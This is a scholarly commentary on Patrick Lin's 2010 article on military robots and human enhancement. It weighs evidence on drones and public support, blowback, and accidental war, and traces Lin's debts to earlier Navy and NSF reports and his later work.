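James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested the link between risk and public support in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). In their survey experiments, Americans read about a possible military operation that would use a randomly assigned kind of force. Respondents were more willing to support drone strikes than the use of ground troops, though Walsh and Schulzke describe the effects of drones as nuanced. The random assignment makes this good evidence that the choice of weapon affects opinion. It is weaker evidence that drones make war more likely, because respondents were judging an imaginary operation and a president may ignore public opinion or shape it. The comparison with ground troops may also exaggerate the effect of drones, since the practical alternative is often a piloted aircraft or a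 cruise missile.

The evidence about leaders comes from particular decisions. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces over Kosovo from high altitude and lost nobody in combat. Blanchard and Taddeo note that critics said this way of fighting put too much of the risk on civilians, and that NATO had not met the condition of last resort. NATO also used drones extensively for surveillance and to mark targets, as Sparrow notes, but crewed aircraft did the bombing. If safety did make that war easier to choose, the safety came mainly from flying high, not from using drones.

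Libya offers more direct evidence. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that a law limiting unauthorised hostilities to 60 days did not apply to the American role in the air war there. Its reasons included that no American ground troops were involved and that there were no American casualties or serious threat of them. Because the campaign was already under way, the case shows how safe fighting can help a war continue, but not that it caused one to start.

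### Whether drone strikes recruit enemies

Lin reports that enemies in the Middle East regarded American robots as cowardly, and that observers expected the resulting anger to help militants recruit. Later studies contradict that expectation. For *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), Aqil Shah interviewed 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the part of Pakistan that American drones struck most often. He found no evidence that the strikes significantly affected recruitment, though his interviewees could only report what they had seen or what they believed about other people's motives.

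Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter reached a darker conclusion in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), which covers 420 US strikes in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016. They estimated that the strikes were responsible for 16 per cent of terrorist attacks there, and for 2,964 deaths. Comparing strikes with later attacks would be misleading, because the United States might strike more when it expected attacks, so they used changes in wind, which affects whether drones can operate but should not otherwise affect terrorism. They also found signs of growing anti-American feeling in newspaper coverage, protests and internet searches.

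The two results are less contradictory than they look, since existing militants can retaliate without recruiting anyone. If Mahmood and Jetter are right, a campaign that does almost no harm to the attacker can still cause thousands of deaths among other people, and any weighing of harms should include them. Neither study compares drones with other weapons, so a piloted air campaign might have provoked just as much violence.

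### Escalation and accidental war

Sparrow also argues that unmanned weapons make accidental war more likely. Unmanned aircraft and submarines could wait for long periods just outside a rival's territory, ready to attack. A country that suspected an attack would have little time to decide whether it was real, and might respond to a false alarm. The danger would grow if the machines could fire without human approval. Asaro gives two examples of such errors from 2003, when Patriot air-defence systems in automatic mode destroyed an American F-18 and a British Tornado after mistaking both jets for incoming missiles. Those errors hit allied aircraft during a war, but a similar error against a rival's aircraft in peacetime could start one. Lin's reply about acid and primitive weapons does not address this argument, because the risk of accidental war does not depend on how terrible war is.

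Erik Lin-Greenberg's research suggests that replacing crewed aircraft with drones can also make a crisis safer. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he had national security professionals play through similar crises in which they lost either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) adds survey experiments and cases from American and Israeli operations. He concludes that drones lead states to use force more often, but that the resulting incidents are less likely to grow into larger conflicts.

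A crisis in June 2019 fits this pattern. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said the strike would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone's lack of a crew helped to contain the crisis, but using a drone may also have helped to cause it, because the United States might not have sent a crewed aircraft on the same flight.

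These findings support the critics' claim that safer fighting encourages the use of force, but they weaken the worked example's assumption that each additional conflict is as deadly as the old ones. The findings apply less well to autonomous weapons, because Lin-Greenberg's players had time to consider what they had lost and how to respond. In Sparrow's accidental war, a machine opens fire before anyone has considered what to do.

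## How the article draws on earlier reports and how later writers have used it

Lin had already published many of these arguments before 2010, in two reports he wrote with colleagues for US government agencies. His points about robots come largely from the report for the Office of Naval Research, and several of his scenarios about enhanced people come from the report for the National Science Foundation.

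### The Navy report on robots

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, examined the risks of robots that could fight without a human operator. They finished the report in December 2008, two years before the article appeared. The report contains the definition of a robot that Lin uses in the article, with the Predator as an example, and the Alan Turing quotation that closes the article.

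The article matches the report most closely in its reply to critics who think robots make war too easy. In the advance text on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society blog, the sentence dismissing deliberately brutal war as foolish is almost the same as the report's, with "our side" in place of "the US". Lin cites the report in the same paragraph but does not mark the sentence as a quotation.

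Lin kept the same answer to the critics but changed the discussion around it. In 2008 he and his co-authors wrote that the critics' objection "hides a logical implication" that nobody should make war more bearable. In 2010 he wrote that it "may imply" this, and he ended by asking how far to take the argument. He also added Robert E. Lee's remark and the appeals to psychology and economics, all of which support the critics. He had become less sure that his answer settled the matter.

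Four of the article's shorter points also follow the report: enemies who cannot match robots will turn to more desperate tactics, other countries will acquire robots too, military robots may spread into space, and some will become security guards at home. The report goes further than the article on other countries acquiring robots. Lin and colleagues considered whether the United States should build autonomous robots first, so that it would have more influence over who else got them. They saw the flaw, that every country thinks it can be trusted with such weapons, and concluded that the answer would probably require new treaties. It is a pity that Lin left this out of the article, which lacks options between a halt and no limits, such as treaties.

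Unlike the article, the report also gives a reason for not stopping research. Its authors considered the precautionary principle, here the rule that work should slow down or stop until researchers have dealt with possible catastrophes. They rejected it for robots because many of the problems did not seem imminent and ethicists could study them while engineers carried on. That reasoning could cease to apply as robots improve, and the authors accepted that the principle might deserve serious attention one day.

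### The report on human enhancement

Allhoff, Lin and colleagues (2009), in *Ethics of Human Enhancement*, answered 25 questions for general readers. Lin took his scenarios about brain implants, superhuman hearing, Ritalin and longer lives from the thirteenth answer, on how enhancement might disrupt society, and made small changes. In the 2010 article, he changed the claim that a job applicant with an implant "would" consistently beat unenhanced rivals to "may", and he had the implant provide Google, an idea from another part of the report. He dropped the more fanciful material, such as people with implanted gills who would need their own property law and police under water. The 2009 scenarios were about the general public, which explains why some of them have little to do with military technology.

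The article also takes its definition of enhancement from Allhoff and colleagues, including the contrast between a patient and an athlete taking steroids. Some of its difficulty in classifying equipment comes from them too. They list binoculars among mere tools in their introduction, but a few pages later they count night-vision binoculars as an enhancement once someone straps them on.

Their fourteenth answer is that social disruption justifies restricting enhancement only if the harm will be clear and serious. (One sentence has "against regulating" where the argument needs the opposite, apparently by mistake.) Their example is the word processor, which ruined the typewriter industry and put thousands of people out of work, though few would want to undo it. Lin makes the same point in the article with the Internet, a comparison he and his co-authors had used in a footnote to the Navy report.

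The typewriter is the better example because it draws attention to the people who lose out. Allhoff and colleagues suggest moving laid-off workers straight into new jobs or training, whereas Lin recommends "anticipatory thinking" without saying what it should lead to. He also omits the exception for clear and serious harm, without which the argument could excuse almost any disruption.

### What was new in 2010

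The article's main addition is treating robots and enhanced soldiers together, which let Lin apply arguments about one to the other. For example, when he repeated the reply to critics of robots, he added enhancement research to the things they would have to give up.

Lin also added the veterans. In the 2009 scenarios, an implant can disrupt the job market only after somebody sells it to the public. In the article, the army pays for a soldier's implant and then discharges the soldier, so military research can reach civilian life without anyone finding a commercial use for it.

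In an endnote, Lin attributes most of his questions about enhanced soldiers to the work of the Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS), based at Arizona State University. He does not separate his own questions from the group's, so some of the article's most useful material may be collective work. The Tufts Institute for Global Leadership's *The Science, Technology, and Ethics of National Security* (2012) quotes the consortium's founding chair, Braden Allenby, who said that the consortium rests on the belief that people can still respond rationally and ethically to such complex changes.

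### Funding and the risk of giving armies cover

Lin acknowledges grants from the Office of Naval Research and the Greenwall Foundation, a private funder of bioethics, and says the opinions are his own. The Navy, which had also paid for the 2008 report, was therefore funding work on whether the kind of technology it was buying might harm society.

In the 2008 report, Lin and colleagues discuss an objection to such arrangements, citing Noel Sharkey. Armed forces could point to the ethicists working on a problem to justify going ahead, without any real plan to reduce the risks. Lin and colleagues reply that the forces would gain real benefits from dealing with the problems, that outsiders can judge the forces' commitment by how much they spend on ethics research, and that it would be obvious if the forces ignored the experts' advice. They concede that this might be discovered too late for anyone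 already harmed.

Spending on ethicists is weak evidence that a military takes their advice seriously, because an organisation that wants them as cover has to pay them too. Outsiders also might not notice that a military had ignored advice if they didn't know what it was building, and the same report concludes that secrecy probably surrounds much of the work on military robots. A named example of a programme that a military changed or cancelled because of ethicists' advice would be more convincing.

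There is some evidence on the other side. The Pentagon was hardly using ethics as cover in 2008, since Lin and his co-authors found that its plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". They also consulted their opponents, thanking Sharkey, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro in the preface. But a sponsor would have welcomed their statement that they did not want to "encumber" research and their closing warning that "irrational public fears" could derail it.

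The article is less reassuring to a sponsor because Lin asks whether anyone should develop these technologies at all and allows that public backlash against military programmes may be warranted. Navy funding did not stop him from raising these issues. It may still have influenced which questions he left open, but that cannot be determined from the text alone.

### The 2013 report on enhanced soldiers

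The clearest later use of the article is Lin's own. In *Enhanced Warfighters*, Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013) cite it on how Jeeps, Humvees and GPS passed into civilian life. They then repeat the figure of 23 million veterans and the worry about what enhanced soldiers will bring home, to which they add addictions. The Greenwall Foundation funded *Enhanced Warfighters* as well. Because Lin is citing himself, this is little evidence of the article's influence on other people, but it shows which parts he thought worth keeping and which needed work.

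Several of the questions about enhanced soldiers reappear almost word for word, including whether recruits may be promised that they can stay enhanced after they leave the military. In the article, Lin used "firewall" when asking whether to restrict some enhancements to elite teams, but in 2013 Lin and colleagues used it for a possible policy of allowing only temporary or reversible enhancements. The later version is an improvement because it no longer raises the prospect of forbidding anyone to return to civilian life.

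They also narrowed the definition of an enhancement to a medical or biological intervention "introduced into the body" that improves performance, appearance or capability beyond what health requires. This excludes equipment a soldier can take off, such as binoculars or even a close-fitting suit.

The 2013 report lists the question of whether enhanced soldiers would make war easier to start. It does not answer the question, but it quotes a 2008 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. JASON thought that a small gain in soldiers' performance should generally make only a small difference to the outcome of a fight, unlike in the Olympics, where a tiny advantage can decide a race. A large gain, such as a much reduced need for sleep, could have a dramatic effect, but only if the enemy did not have it too. This supports Lin's guess that critics had spared enhancement because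 its benefits are gradual. It also suggests that the worry would become serious if only one side made a large gain.

Most of the 2013 report is about how to decide whether a particular enhancement is acceptable, which the article never attempted. Its authors thought the ordinary rules of medical ethics did not fit military life, so they proposed nine conditions. The enhancement must serve a legitimate military purpose, be reasonably necessary for it, and do more good than harm. It must not degrade the soldier, and its burdens must be as small as possible, which favours temporary or reversible effects. The remaining conditions concern consent, openness, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and the accountability of commanding officers.

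The authors give consent only a limited role. One of their examples is the form that US Navy pilots signed before taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine, to stay awake on long missions. According to the form, taking the drug was voluntary, but a commander might declare pilots unfit to fly if they refused it.

To explain how benefits can outweigh risks, they imagine an enhancement with a 20 per cent chance of seriously harming a soldier's health. They think it would be permissible if it made a mission efficient enough to reduce the chance of a comparable injury by 30 per cent. The example works only if both figures are percentage points. Suppose that 10 soldiers in 100 would otherwise suffer such an injury. A 30 per cent cut would spare three of them, while the enhancement would harm 20.

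The nine conditions are mainly about the soldier. The authors mention returning veterans in their introduction but leave most discussion of wider social effects to a later chapter of "other considerations", partly to keep the framework simple. They say ethics and public policy require attention to these effects, though the law does not. But an enhancement could meet all nine conditions and still put civilians out of work, so the framework does not answer the article's opening question.

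The 2013 report also weakens the earlier case for letting research and ethics proceed side by side. It presents robots as a warning of what happens when ethics falls behind. The United States had no ground robots in Iraq when it invaded in 2003, but it had about 12,000 by 2008, the year Lin and his co-authors judged that many of the problems were not imminent. Most of those machines were remotely controlled, so the earlier judgement about autonomous robots may have been reasonable. But the increase shows how little time ethicists may have once an army wants a technology.

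### The reprint and later work by others

Routledge reprinted the article in *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, a collection of papers from the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Lin's chapter comes just before a debate about autonomous weapons, in which Ronald Arkin defends them and Ryan Tonkens and Noel Sharkey oppose them. The second half of the book is about cyberwar. Judging by the titles, only Lin's chapter deals with enhanced soldiers. The editors included direct replies to Arkin and to Randall Dipert, who wrote on cyberwar, but none to Lin.

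The reprint made the article easier to find, but it is not independent evidence of the article's influence. Two of the three editors, George Lucas and Bradley Strawser, had written for the same special issue as Lin. Lucas and another contributor to that issue, Edward Barrett, were consultants on *Enhanced Warfighters*.

Lin took the worry about easier wars from earlier critics, and later writers who make similar arguments did not necessarily take them from him. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* overlaps a good deal with his article. It treats social disruption as a moral concern alongside human autonomy, justice and well-being, and proposes that states weigh necessity and proportionality before they acquire a technology, a test that Lin does not include. It also says that the Internet's inventors, though paid by the Pentagon, simply wanted to help researchers collaborate.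 If that is right, the Internet, Lin's favourite precedent, owes less to military aims than he suggests.

The same work includes an example that gives reason to doubt Lin's faith in thinking ahead. Before the First World War, the British foresaw that submarines would be disruptive, and their countermeasures were so good that they lost no dreadnoughts, their most powerful battleships, to German submarines. But they had not protected their merchant ships, which the submarines attacked instead, with such devastating results that the head of the navy, Sir John Jellicoe, had to resign.
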